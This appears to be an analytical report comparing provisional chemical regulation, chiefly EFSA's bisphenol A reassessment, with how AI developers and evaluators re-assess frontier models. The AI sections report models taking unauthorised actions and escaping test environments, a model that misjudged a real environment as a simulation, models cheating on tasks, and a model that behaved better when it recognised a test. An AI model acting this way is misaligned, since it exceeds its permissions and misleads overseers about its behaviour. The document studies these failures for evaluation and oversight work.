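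Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing old test records and found signs of unauthorised access, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It resumed internal tests after a brief pause, with a monitor that blocks attempts to escape the test environment, and had resumed external tests by 31 August. Anthropic asked its partners to isolate tests from the internet by default, check this before each evaluation, tell the model exactly what it may attack, and monitor it in real time.

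Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some of the riskiest parts were waiting for a manual review or a better monitor. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that when the company disclosed this, it also called for slower development across the industry.

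A developer that stops its cybersecurity tests also stops learning how dangerous its model is, so a long halt would delay the reassessment. Suspending a pesticide doesn't have this drawback, because toxicologists can go on feeding DCPA to rats after EPA has banned its use in fields. OpenAI partly allowed for this delay by moving its safety and alignment work into the more secure systems first.

The companies chose these pauses themselves. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that commitment in February 2026. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. A pause that depends on the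 company's own judgement is least reliable when a competitor is about to release a better model. In August, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

### Whether provisional measures end

A provisional measure may become permanent without anyone proving that it is necessary. The Commission has extended both of the French measures under REACH, a 2013 restriction on ammonium salts in cellulose insulation after 21 months and a 2019 restriction on creosote-treated wood after 32 months. EFSA's temporary guidance value for bisphenol A lasted eight years. Officials are more likely to be blamed for harm that follows lifting a restriction too early than for leaving it in place.

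The French extensions are weak evidence of this problem, because France had to start an EU procedure in each case. If a restriction had lapsed before the EU decided, the product could have returned to the market and then disappeared again. A deadline for the next step is more useful than a short limit on the measure. The American 90-day rule works this way, since EPA can keep an emergency suspension only if it commits to arguing for cancellation. An AI developer could similarly set itself a date by which it must either publish a finding or say publicly which tests it still needs. Without that deadline, it may lose interest in the question once it has released a newer model.

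Precautionary labels may also lose their meaning. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the EA Forum, was confused by Anthropic's distinction between a model that had reached the higher level and one treated as if it had, and wondered whether it meant that Anthropic had not technically broken an earlier commitment. The concern is fair, because a company could apply the safeguards for a dangerous model while avoiding other duties that depend on a formal finding. And if a developer can never rule out danger, every new model gets the same label, and the label no longer distinguishes the more dangerous models from the rest.

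The label is still useful for deciding which safeguards to apply. A risk that is "not ruled out" can lead to the same protections as one that is "found", provided the developer states clearly which it means. OpenAI did so in its announcements about Astra, but the distinction was easily lost. On 18 August, Fortune reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, two weeks before OpenAI announced that conclusion.

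It would also help if developers and regulators sometimes lifted provisional measures after finding that the danger did not exist. The emergency suspension of DCPA and the provisional classification of Astra were both later confirmed. But if authorities act when there is a 17 per cent chance of an error in the earlier assessment, about five in six of their provisional measures should prove unnecessary. An authority that never lifts one is probably either waiting too long to impose them or not checking whether the danger is real.

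## Redoing a chemical assessment: the case of bisphenol A

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used to make polycarbonate, a hard transparent plastic, and the epoxy resins that line food and drink cans. Small amounts pass into food. EFSA has set a guidance value for BPA three times since 2006, and the latest, published in 2023, is 250,000 times lower than the first. Leist, Buettner and colleagues point out in *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* (2024) that a range this wide covers much of the distance between highly toxic and relatively harmless substances.

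The values range from milligrams to nanograms. A microgram (µg) is a thousandth of a milligram, and a nanogram (ng) is a thousandth of a microgram.

### The values of 2006 and 2015

In 2006 EFSA relied on studies that had followed rats over three generations and mice over two. High doses reduced the animals' body weight and the weight of their livers and kidneys, but 5 mg/kg per day did not. EFSA divided that dose by the usual factor of 100:

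5 mg/kg ÷ 100 = 0.05 mg/kg, or 50 µg/kg per day

*Re-evaluation of the risks to public health* (Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues, 2023), EFSA's latest opinion on BPA, lists the reviews that followed. In 2008 EFSA considered whether people of different ages process BPA differently enough to justify a different value, and decided that they do not. In 2010 it reviewed all the recent toxicology and again found no reason to change the value. In 2011 the French food safety agency published reports that seemed to contradict this conclusion. EFSA kept its value but acknowledged that it might need to review the evidence more deeply, including American low-dose studies still under way.

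*Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2025), by ChemSec, a group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, counts another review in 2009 and describes the whole series as "too little, too late". This criticism is only partly fair. The study behind the 2023 value did not appear until 2016, so no earlier review could have used it.

EFSA lowered the value for the first time in 2015, using a change in the kidney weight of mice. A benchmark dose calculation gave a starting dose of 8,960 µg/kg in mice, which EFSA converted to an equivalent human dose of 609 µg/kg. It then divided by 25 for differences between species and between people, and by another 6 because of open questions about BPA's effects on the breast, reproduction, behaviour, metabolism and the immune system:

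609 µg/kg ÷ 150 = 4 µg/kg per day

Estimated intake from food was below this value, so EFSA saw no health concern. It called the value temporary because it was waiting for better data, above all from a two-year rat study by the US National Toxicology Program. In 2016 the Dutch authorities asked EFSA to look again, citing research on the immune system. EFSA thought the studies suggested an effect but were not robust enough to change the value. It promised to consider them in the full reassessment that the European Commission requested the same year.

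### Settling the rules in advance

By then there were hundreds of studies on BPA, and many contradicted each other. Assessors who choose which studies to include after seeing the results can steer the outcome, even without meaning to. The Commission therefore asked EFSA to write a protocol before starting the new assessment. According to EFSA's *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health* (2023), a plain-language summary of the opinion, independent scientists drafted the protocol with experts appointed by seven governments, including Germany's. EFSA invited public comments on the draft and published the final version in December 2017.

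The protocol covered evidence published since 2013 that EFSA had not already evaluated. It included animal studies only if they had tested doses of 10 mg/kg per day or less, roughly the dose that the 2015 assessment had used as its starting point. EFSA searched the scientific literature and, between March and October 2018, also asked companies, researchers and others to send in published or unpublished data. It screened all the evidence in the same way, regardless of source.

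EFSA tested its method for grading studies before using it. The method sorted studies into three tiers of reliability, but in the first trial it put every animal study in the top or bottom tier. EFSA then rewrote the method's questions and allowed experts to move a study to another tier if they gave a reason. In a second trial on 40 studies, the automatic grade matched the experts' judgement in 43 of 47 appraisals.

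EFSA also regraded studies that it had used in 2015 and 2016. In 24 of 26 appraisals, the new method was about as strict as the old one or stricter. This check was useful because more lenient grading could also have lowered the guidance value.

### The cut-off date

Hardy and colleagues recommend setting a cut-off date. EFSA first chose 30 August 2018 to include the American study, then moved the date to 15 October when that study came out late. It also accepted some related papers published after October because their raw data were already public. For DNA damage, it extended the search to July 2021 and re-examined the older studies. It had to address that question first because regulators normally assume that a substance that damages DNA directly has no safe dose. EFSA concluded that BPA was unlikely to damage DNA directly.

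The drawback of a cut-off date is that the evidence ages while the assessors work. EFSA adopted its opinion on bisphenol A in December 2022, more than four years after the main cut-off date.

The starting date caused more trouble. BfR, the German risk assessment institute, objected that EFSA had not given enough weight to relevant studies from before 2013 or after 2018. EFSA had left out the earlier ones because previous opinions had covered them. This saved a great deal of work, but except for the research on DNA damage, EFSA never weighed the old and new studies together using the same method.

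EFSA asked whether the new studies undermined its old conclusions. For example, the new evidence on kidneys was inconsistent, but EFSA did not treat this as refuting its earlier finding of kidney damage, because that damage had appeared at 50 mg/kg per day and above, well beyond the doses in the new studies. EFSA therefore kept the kidney finding, but no longer based the guidance value on it once it had accepted other effects at much lower doses.

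### Weighing conflicting studies

EFSA sorted the results into eight areas of health, such as reproduction and the immune system, and then into clusters of related measurements. For each cluster, it judged how likely it was that BPA caused the effect. Only effects it rated "likely" or "very likely" went forward to the dose calculations.

EFSA did not rate any effect in humans as likely. It rated a link with asthma and allergies "as likely as not". In the trial of the grading method, all the human studies had fallen into the lowest tier, mainly because they estimated exposure from a single urine sample. In animals, EFSA rated several effects as likely, including changes in immune cells, sperm, ovaries, behaviour and uric acid, a waste product in the blood.

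The American programme, CLARITY-BPA, had two parts. In the core study, government scientists followed standard test guidelines and gave rats BPA for up to two years, beginning before birth. University researchers then looked for further effects in rats raised and dosed in the same way, without knowing which dose each animal had received.

The core study found no consistent pattern of harm below 25,000 µg/kg per day. At that dose, BPA may have affected the female reproductive organs and the pituitary gland in males. If EFSA had decided that the core study resolved all its open questions, it could have dropped the extra factor of 6 and raised the guidance value to about 24 µg/kg (609 ÷ 25). But it also had to consider the university results and many other experiments, some of which had found effects at far lower doses.

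### From mouse cells to a human dose

The lowest starting dose came from a mouse experiment published by Luo and colleagues in 2016. They gave pregnant mice BPA in drinking water at 0.475, 4.75 or 47.5 µg/kg per day, and continued until the pups were three weeks old. They then counted Th17 cells in the pups' spleens. These immune cells help fight fungal infections but also play a part in inflammation. Leist and colleagues report that Th17 cells made up about 1.2 per cent of the cells counted in untreated females, 2.1 per cent at the middle dose and 3.2 per cent at the highest.

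EFSA based its benchmark dose on a 40 per cent increase in the share of Th17 cells, from 1.2 to about 1.7 per cent. The lower end of the estimated dose was 0.53 µg/kg per day. The highest dose without an effect in the experiment was 0.475 µg/kg, so the older method would have given almost the same starting dose.

The next step was to convert this into a human dose. EFSA compared how much BPA circulates in the blood over time after a mouse and a person swallow the same dose per kilogram. Its estimate for mice was only 0.0155 times the human figure, so a person would need about one sixty-fifth of the mouse's dose to reach the same level:

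0.53 µg/kg × 0.0155 = 0.0082 µg/kg, or 8.2 ng/kg per day

EFSA divided this by 2.5, in case human tissue is more sensitive than that of mice, and by 10 for differences between people. It also asked its experts how likely it was that some other harmful effect began below 8.2 ng/kg. Their average answer was between 57 and 73 per cent, although individual experts differed widely. EFSA added a factor of 2, to bring the starting dose down to a level at which the experts thought the chance was about even. The full factor was therefore 2.5 × 10 × 2:

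8.2 ng/kg ÷ 50 = 0.16 ng/kg, which EFSA rounded to 0.2 ng/kg per day

The table shows all three derivations, in µg/kg per day.

| | 2006 | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Body and organ weight in rats and mice | Kidney weight in mice | Share of Th17 cells in mice |
| Starting dose in animals | 5,000 | 8,960 | 0.53 |
| Equivalent human dose | Not calculated | 609 | 0.0082 |
| Uncertainty factor | 100 | 150 | 50 |
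| Guidance value | 50 | 4 (temporary) | 0.0002 |

The factor of 50 looks more lenient than the 100 used in 2006, but it isn't. The 100 included a standard factor of 4 for differences in how animals and people process a substance. In 2023 EFSA replaced that 4 with its own estimate of about 65. The fall since 2006 therefore breaks down as follows:

- The new starting dose lowered the value about 9,400-fold (5,000 ÷ 0.53).
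- The new conversion from mice to people lowered it another 16-fold (65 ÷ 4).
- The extra uncertainty factor halved it.

Together these changes lower the guidance value about 300,000-fold, or 250,000-fold after rounding the result up to 0.2 ng/kg. If EFSA had kept the 5 mg/kg from 2006 and applied the 2023 conversion and factors, the guidance value would have been about 1.6 µg/kg, less than half the temporary value. With the Th17 result and the old factor of 100, it would have been 5.3 ng/kg. Most of the fall therefore came from the change in starting dose.

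The guidance value would have fallen steeply even without the finding about immune cells. The starting doses for sperm movement, ovarian follicles (which contain the eggs) and uric acid were at most seven times higher than the one for Th17 immune cells. Without the Th17 result, the same factors would have given a guidance value of 1.1 ng/kg or less, still about 3,500 times below the 2015 value. Defending the old value therefore required rejecting several kinds of low-dose study, as EFSA's critics did.

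### The public consultation

EFSA published a draft opinion in December 2021 and took comments until 22 February 2022. It also held an online meeting with interested parties and later published its answers to every comment. The draft guidance value, 0.04 ng/kg, was even lower than the final one. Leist and colleagues give the same starting dose in mice for both opinions, so the fivefold increase in the guidance value came from later steps in the calculation. BfR had criticised one of these steps, the conversion from mice to people.

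The consultation did not settle the main disagreements. When EFSA and another agency disagree on a substantive scientific question, EU law requires them either to resolve it or to send the Commission a joint public document explaining the disagreement. EFSA wrote one such document with BfR and another with the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which has an interest because BPA can pass into medicines from their packaging. The rule is sensible because it makes each side answer the other's arguments in public. But it does not appoint anyone to settle the dispute, and the Commission still had to decide what to do about BPA without an agreed guidance value.

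### Whether a change in immune cells is harm

Toxicologists distinguish an illness or visible damage, such as asthma or infertility, from an earlier change in the body that may lead to it. In the joint document, EMA (2023) accepted that the mice had more Th17 cells. But it would use such an early change to set a limit only with direct evidence that the change leads to the harm. It saw no such evidence for Th17 cells, and it did not think that a lower follicle count in one mouse study showed reduced fertility in people.

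BfR similarly argued that the healthy mice with extra Th17 cells showed no inflammation and that nobody had looked for the effect in any other species. CLARITY-BPA tested rats for more than 530 possible effects on the immune system and found no harm, even at a dose 125 million times EFSA's new guidance value.

EFSA replied that the World Health Organization's definition of an adverse effect does not require illness. Th17 cells and the signalling molecules they release are involved in psoriasis and some forms of asthma, and drugs that target these molecules work against some kinds of chronic inflammation. EFSA also pointed out that CLARITY-BPA had not measured Th17 cells in mice. It conceded that these cells had no direct link to the most common type of allergy, and that nobody knew how large an increase in them would cause disease.

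EFSA's approach is reasonable for a value meant to protect people over a lifetime, because proof of illness often comes only after people have become ill. But it changes what the guidance value means. Someone who takes in 1,000 times as much BPA as the new value allows is not necessarily likely to become ill, and EFSA acknowledges in its joint document with EMA that exceeding the value may not cause harm.

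### Which studies to trust

EMA mostly judges medicines on studies that companies carry out under official test guidelines and strict record-keeping rules. EFSA considered both guideline and academic studies because it was not assessing a company's application. Guideline studies are easier to check and compare, but they measure only the effects listed in the guideline. EFSA observed that they would not have detected the loss of ovarian follicles.

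*European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)*, a commentary, supports EFSA and the use of independent research on early signs of chronic disease. That is a good argument for admitting academic studies in general, but it doesn't make any particular study reliable.

The experiment by Luo and colleagues had serious weaknesses. The mice lived in polycarbonate cages, which can release BPA, and nobody had tested their feed for it. If the cages and feed supplied another 5 µg/kg a day, for example, the middle group would have received nearly 10 µg/kg instead of 4.75, and EFSA's starting dose would be too low. Leist and colleagues add that ordinary rodent feed usually contains soy, which has hormone-like effects of its own and may influence Th17 cells. The raw data were also unavailable.

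The two sides also disagree about whether anyone has confirmed the result. EFSA cited more recent mouse studies that found the effect at similar doses, while Leist and colleagues maintain that no one has confirmed it independently. EFSA's systematic search ended in 2018, so EFSA may have picked up later studies that supported the result and missed others that didn't.

BfR's objection to the conversion factor is easier to test because it concerns a measurement rather than the meaning of harm. EFSA's figure for mice came from a study that took blood from one or two animals at a time and stopped after an hour. BfR preferred two studies that had followed more animals for 24 hours. Its estimates of the factor ranged from 0.19 to 1.56, about 12 to 100 times EFSA's 0.0155. With BfR's middle estimate of 0.56, EFSA's guidance value would have been about 6 ng/kg instead of 0.2. EFSA had looked at two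 newer mouse studies but decided that they added little.

Leist and colleagues suggest letting agencies commission a new experiment when existing ones contradict each other. Since 2021, EU food law has allowed the Commission to ask EFSA to do this in exceptional cases. BPA looks like an ideal candidate. The animal part of the Th17 experiment takes about nine weeks, and laboratories could repeat it with BPA-free cages and feed, and with higher doses to see whether the mice became ill. A clear result would show whether there was an effect, although it would not settle what counts as harm.

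### A value 1,000 times higher

BfR published a guidance value on 19 April 2023, the same day as EFSA's opinion. BfR's *Bisphenol A* (2023) uses two studies in which BPA reduced the sperm counts of adult rats, with starting doses of 26 and 50 µg/kg per day. BfR used a range of plausible values for each uncertainty, such as the difference between rats and people, instead of dividing by fixed factors. This produced a range of possible guidance values for each study, from 0.14 to 39 µg/kg per day for the first and from 0.20 to 78 for the second. BfR averaged the two lower ends and rounded the result to 0.2 µg/kg per day, which is 1,000 times EFSA's value but 20 times lower than the temporary value of 2015.

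The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not accept BfR's evidence either. COT's draft discussion paper *Evaluations by Regulatory bodies since the EFSA 2023 Opinion* (2025) reports that in 2024 the FDA compared the same two rat studies with two others that found no effect on sperm. The FDA considered the negative studies stronger and kept 5 mg/kg per day, the dose on which EFSA based its 2006 value, as the highest dose without harm.

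COT, the committee that advises the British government on toxic chemicals in food, agreed that the old value needed lowering but did not think the evidence supported one as low as EFSA's. To protect consumers sooner, COT (2025) compared how EFSA and BfR had weighed the evidence instead of starting a long assessment of its own. It judged BfR's approach more robust and adopted 0.2 µg/kg, according to BFFF, a frozen food trade association. This saved time, but it also made COT's value depend on BfR's decision to review in detail only the effects that EFSA had found most important.

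### The ban on food-contact uses

The Commission had not asked EFSA to update its estimates of how much BPA people take in, so EFSA compared its new guidance value with old ones, based mostly on data collected between 2008 and 2012. By those estimates, adults took in about 0.1 to 0.4 µg/kg a day from food, or 500 to 2,000 times the new guidance value, and children took in up to 0.9 µg/kg. BfR thought intake had since fallen and declined to draw a conclusion about risk without new data. On the old figures, though, the most exposed adults took in twice BfR's own guidance value, and the most exposed children took in more than four times that value.

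The EU had been tightening its rules on BPA for years. It banned BPA from baby bottles in 2011, and after EFSA's 2015 opinion it cut the amount allowed to pass from plastic into food from 0.6 to 0.05 mg per kilogram of food. In 2017, ECHA also identified BPA as a substance of very high concern because it harms reproduction and disrupts hormones.

In December 2024 the Commission adopted a ban on BPA in most materials that touch food. The ban entered into force in January 2025, and manufacturers and importers had 18 months to adapt, until 20 July 2026. Do Rzeczy's *Rewolucja w sklepach. Niedługo wchodzi zakaz* reports that tins for fruit, vegetables and fish have until 2028, and that coatings inside large storage tanks and some membranes used in making juice and alcoholic drinks are exempt. LatestLY's *EU Ban on BPA Chemical in Food Packaging Takes Effect* reports that the ban also covers other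 bisphenols and applies to reusable items such as water bottles and lunch boxes. Shops can generally sell older stock, but Trautwein's *EU beschließt drastisches Verbot* reports that affected kitchenware will disappear from shelves from 2027.

Britain may adopt a similar ban. The Food Standards Agency consulted on one until 24 December 2025 and will make a recommendation to ministers, who will decide. It proposed the ban after COT's review, even though COT had preferred a guidance value 1,000 times higher than EFSA's. The United States has no nationwide ban on BPA in food packaging, though it stopped the use of BPA in baby bottles in 2012 and in infant formula packaging in 2013.

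## Re-evaluating an AI model

EFSA took about six years to reassess bisphenol A, and the molecule did not change in that time. AI evaluators often have only weeks, and the model, its tools, the tests and the testers' skill may all have changed since the last assessment. A new score is hard to interpret until evaluators know which of these changes affected it.

A full re-evaluation takes seven steps:

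1. Fix the version of the model, the tools and the safeguards under test.
2. Rerun the old tests in the old way, for comparison.
3. Improve the elicitation and run them again.
4. Correct faulty tasks.
5. Add new tests where the old ones have become too easy or miss a risk.
6. Rescore earlier models on the corrected and new tests.
7. Restate the judgement of risk, with the reasons for any change.

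### Fixing what is under test

A developer may sell the same model in more than one form. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, 2026). If evaluators tested Mythos 5 for hacking skills one year and Fable 5 the next, the score would probably fall even though the weights are identical.

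Developers also save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and a later checkpoint can be noticeably better. The UK AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, on breaking into a simulated network. The earlier one finished the task in 3 of 10 runs and the newer one in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint is probably more capable, but ten runs each are too few to tell by how much. If the two were equally good and 9 of the 20 runs succeeded, the newer one would still have at least 6 of those successes by chance about 18 per cent of the time.

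Evaluators often have to start before the final checkpoint exists. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Anthropic now reviews its most capable models before its staff use them widely, and it acknowledges that the evidence comes mostly or entirely from older checkpoints. The company partly makes up for this by first trying a new model in places with better controls.

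### Separating the model from the method

Suppose the invented model that completed 40 of 100 tasks, against a threshold of 60, now has a successor. The evaluators have also improved their prompts and tools. They run both models with both methods:

| | Last year's method | This year's method |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 40 | 52 |
| This year's model | 45 | 61 |

Most of the 21-task rise, from 40 for the old model to 61 for the new one, comes from better testing. The new model beats the old one by only 5 tasks when both are tested with last year's method, and by 9 with this year's. If the developer published only the 40 and the 61, the new model would seem far more dangerous than the old one.

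The 52 is the most important number for the prior assessment. It means the old model was only 8 tasks short of the threshold, not 20 as it had seemed, and people may still be using that model.

To fill in the whole table, evaluators need the old model, prompts and tools. They can't take the top row from an old publication, because the product may have changed since. OpenAI warns in its system cards that comparison scores for its earlier models may differ from those in the earlier cards, because it tests the latest versions of those models.

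### Why an old failure counts for less over time

Testers can prove that a model is able to do a task by getting it to do it, but if they fail, the model may still be able to do it with different testers, prompts or tools.

If a model solves a task on 5 per cent of its attempts, a test that allows one attempt will nearly always record a failure, but with 20 attempts the chance of at least one success is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20). Some of Anthropic's early evaluations lacked techniques such as taking the best of many attempts, and Anthropic has since tracked such gaps systematically. Even 100 failures in a row don't prove that a model can't do a task, because a model that succeeds 3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of failing 100 times in a row (0.97^100).

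This calculation matters only if the user can tell which of the 20 answers is right. That is easy with attack software, which either works or doesn't, but much harder with a laboratory procedure that takes weeks to try. A model's earlier failure therefore probably loses its value as evidence faster in cybersecurity than in biology.

Better prompts and tools can also let a model succeed at a task it failed before, so a negative result needs a date and a description of the effort behind it. Evaluators can retest a finding such as "Failed in 20 attempts with a web browser and two days of work on the prompts" a year later. If the model still fails with the best methods available by then, the finding is stronger because the second test was harder.

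### If the model recognises the test

More attempts don't help if the model can recognize a test and behaves differently during it. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

The report also includes an experiment, described by thezvi, that shows the problem. Anthropic trained an early copy of Claude Opus 4.8 to get the highest score on each task, honestly or not. On a programming test, it cheated more often than a copy without the extra training, as expected. When the researchers presented the same set-up as a test for cheating, the trained copy cheated significantly less, and it often wrote in its reasoning that the test called for not cheating. Presenting the set-up this way made no significant difference to the other copy.

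An evaluator who had run only the version labelled as a test for cheating would have judged the model much safer than it was. Repeating that version would have narrowed the margin of error without correcting the result, because repetition reduces random error but not an error that affects every run. Changing how the test was presented exposed the problem. A rerun can therefore show that a model misbehaves, or that its behaviour depends on how the test looks, but good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

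Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, relying largely on tests in which they do badly at hiding their reasoning or actions. As thezvi objects, a model with such capabilities might be able to hide them in those tests.

Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. In one of the security tests that went wrong in 2026, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a certain software package would be an attack if its environment were real, but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar quotes Anthropic's account and criticises the company for taking about three months to notice the earliest incident.

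Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 past evaluation runs. Evaluators can re-evaluate a model without running it again by searching old records for a problem that nobody had in mind at the time, but only if the developer has kept those records.

### Correcting the tests

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes. In January 2026 METR moved to a new set of tasks, which it called Time Horizon 1.1, and its estimate for the unchanged model rose to 5 hours 20 minutes. In March it fixed a problem in its analysis, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A full 20 per cent reduction would put Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 16 minutes.

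A single scoring decision made a much bigger difference to METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it tested in June 2026. Sol cheated on some tasks, and the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted those attempts.

There is no obviously correct way to count cheats. Treating a cheat as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, while treating it as a failure may understate what the model could have done honestly. Treating it as a failure also ignores the skill involved in finding the loophole, which may matter more to an assessor of cybersecurity risk than the task itself. METR did not consider the figures robust. Publishing all three was more useful than choosing one, because readers can see how much the result depends on the counting method.

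Faulty tasks are common even in carefully made tests. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In June 2026, after a review, Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems.

A wrong answer in the marking key usually makes a model look weaker, since it gets no credit for solving the problem. Suppose 10 tasks in a 100-task test have such errors, and a model scores 55 with no credit on those 10. Once the evaluators remove the faulty tasks, its score is 55 out of 90, or 61 per cent, which puts it above a 60 per cent threshold that it had seemed safely below. The evaluators can re-mark the saved answers if only the key was wrong, but if the question itself was wrong, they have to rerun every model they want to compare.

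Tests also stop being useful when the best models pass nearly everything. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the Risk Report did not adequately support this claim. Scores on most of the tests of autonomous work had reached their ceiling, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 staff.

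By August, Anthropic had a new test, CoBench, in which a model has to find the root causes of problems from inside the company that people have already solved. The company treats a score of 85 per cent as the level at which a model could fully replace its research staff. According to thezvi, Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3. Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release, scored 62.8.

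These scores give a clearer picture than a staff survey, but they don't rank the models fairly. Anthropic had removed the tasks that Mythos Preview solves reliably, which lowered that model's score. On Anthropic's index of general capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which thezvi estimates is about a month of progress. Model 2 would look like a routine update to someone who knew only the index, but like a large step towards automated research to someone who knew only CoBench.

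### A safety case that continues after release

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could keep estimating the risk from a model after releasing it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper's hypothetical developer has a model that would be dangerous without safeguards, so the argument depends on how well the safeguards work.

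Experts on the threat first write a realistic set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each red-team member obtains and how long it takes. Account bans would interrupt this work, so a separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time to the results.

The developer next converts hours into risk. Clymer and colleagues consider novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer estimates how much time these novices would be willing to devote to an attack and how their chance of success rises with the time they put in. Any time they spend getting past the safeguards leaves less for the attack itself.

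Suppose that 50 novices a year would each devote up to three months to an attack, and that the developer's limit is 0.2 additional successful attacks a year:

| | Time left for the attack | Chance of success per person | Successful attacks per year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 3 months | 0.1% | 0.05 | – |
| Model without safeguards | 3 months | 1% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Safeguards that take 2 months to evade | 1 month | 0.3% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
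| Same safeguards after a new jailbreak | 2½ months | 0.8% | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The model is within the limit when its safeguards work. Suppose someone then posts a jailbreak that cuts the evasion time from two months to two weeks. The added risk rises from 0.10 to 0.35 and exceeds the limit, even though neither the model nor the attackers have changed.

After a model's release, the red team keeps looking for ways past the safeguards, including on social media and black markets. The team can include outsiders who are paid a bounty for what they find. The developer is supposed to act before the estimated risk reaches the limit, by repairing the weak safeguard or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model.

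Clymer and colleagues assume that a developer needs a month to repair failed safeguards, but they stress that the month is a placeholder for each developer's own cautious estimate. The developer therefore has to show that the risk will stay below the limit for at least the next month, even if the safeguards suddenly stop working. In the example, a complete failure adds risk at a rate of 0.45 attacks a year, or about 0.04 in the month before the repair. If the repair took a year, the failure would add the full 0.45.

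This method produces a number that can go up or down with each round of testing, so the developer can see how much a new jailbreak matters. The number is uncertain because nobody has good data on how many people would attempt an attack or when they would give up, and the developer has to rely on surveys of experts. But if the same guesses go into every estimate, a sharp rise from one month to the next is still informative.

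The safety case also assumes that the red team is at least as capable and determined as the attackers, that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and that the safeguards stay switched on. At Anthropic, the last assumption turned out to be false for one large group of users.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic introduced its filters against biological weapons work with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the filters did not run on conversations between Anthropic's models and the outside contractors who give feedback on the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the August 2026 Risk Report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a cybersecurity blog, reports that there were roughly 50,000 contractors and that their employers,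 but not Anthropic, had vetted them.

The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging of what they would have flagged, so the gap did not appear in the logs. A red team attacking the public product would not have found it either, because the filters were working there.

Anthropic then had one of its models search 133 million stored exchanges. The model flagged 62 conversations that were not part of authorised testing, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. This result is reassuring, but it depends on a single model's search. Anthropic also argues that a novice would need weeks of sustained help to build a weapon.

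According to thezvi, Anthropic nevertheless used its August report to change the February rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The cybersecurity blog specifies that this rating covers known weapons, not new ones. Anthropic made the change because it had been wrong about which safeguards were running, although no model had changed. It acknowledged the error in the six-month-old report when it could have just given a higher rating from August onwards.

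Anthropic's policy encourages this kind of correction by requiring each Risk Report to discuss any noteworthy cases in which the company's safeguards differed, even temporarily, from those described in the previous report, and what the differences meant for overall risk. Anthropic must also report when it missed its goals for improving safety. The rule has a gap, because a company can report only the deviations it has noticed, and this one had already lasted through the February report.

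### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models since October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the models that the company had deployed by that summer. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview followed. The wording of the ratings changed gradually until August 2026:

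| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those deployed by summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

For a short time, the system card gave the June risk rating as "low" in its summary and "very low" in a later section. Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. A reader comparing the two versions of the summary might have mistaken the correction for a lower assessment of the risk. In the same list of corrections, Anthropic admits that it had described a change in how it graded one test before applying that change to the scores it published.

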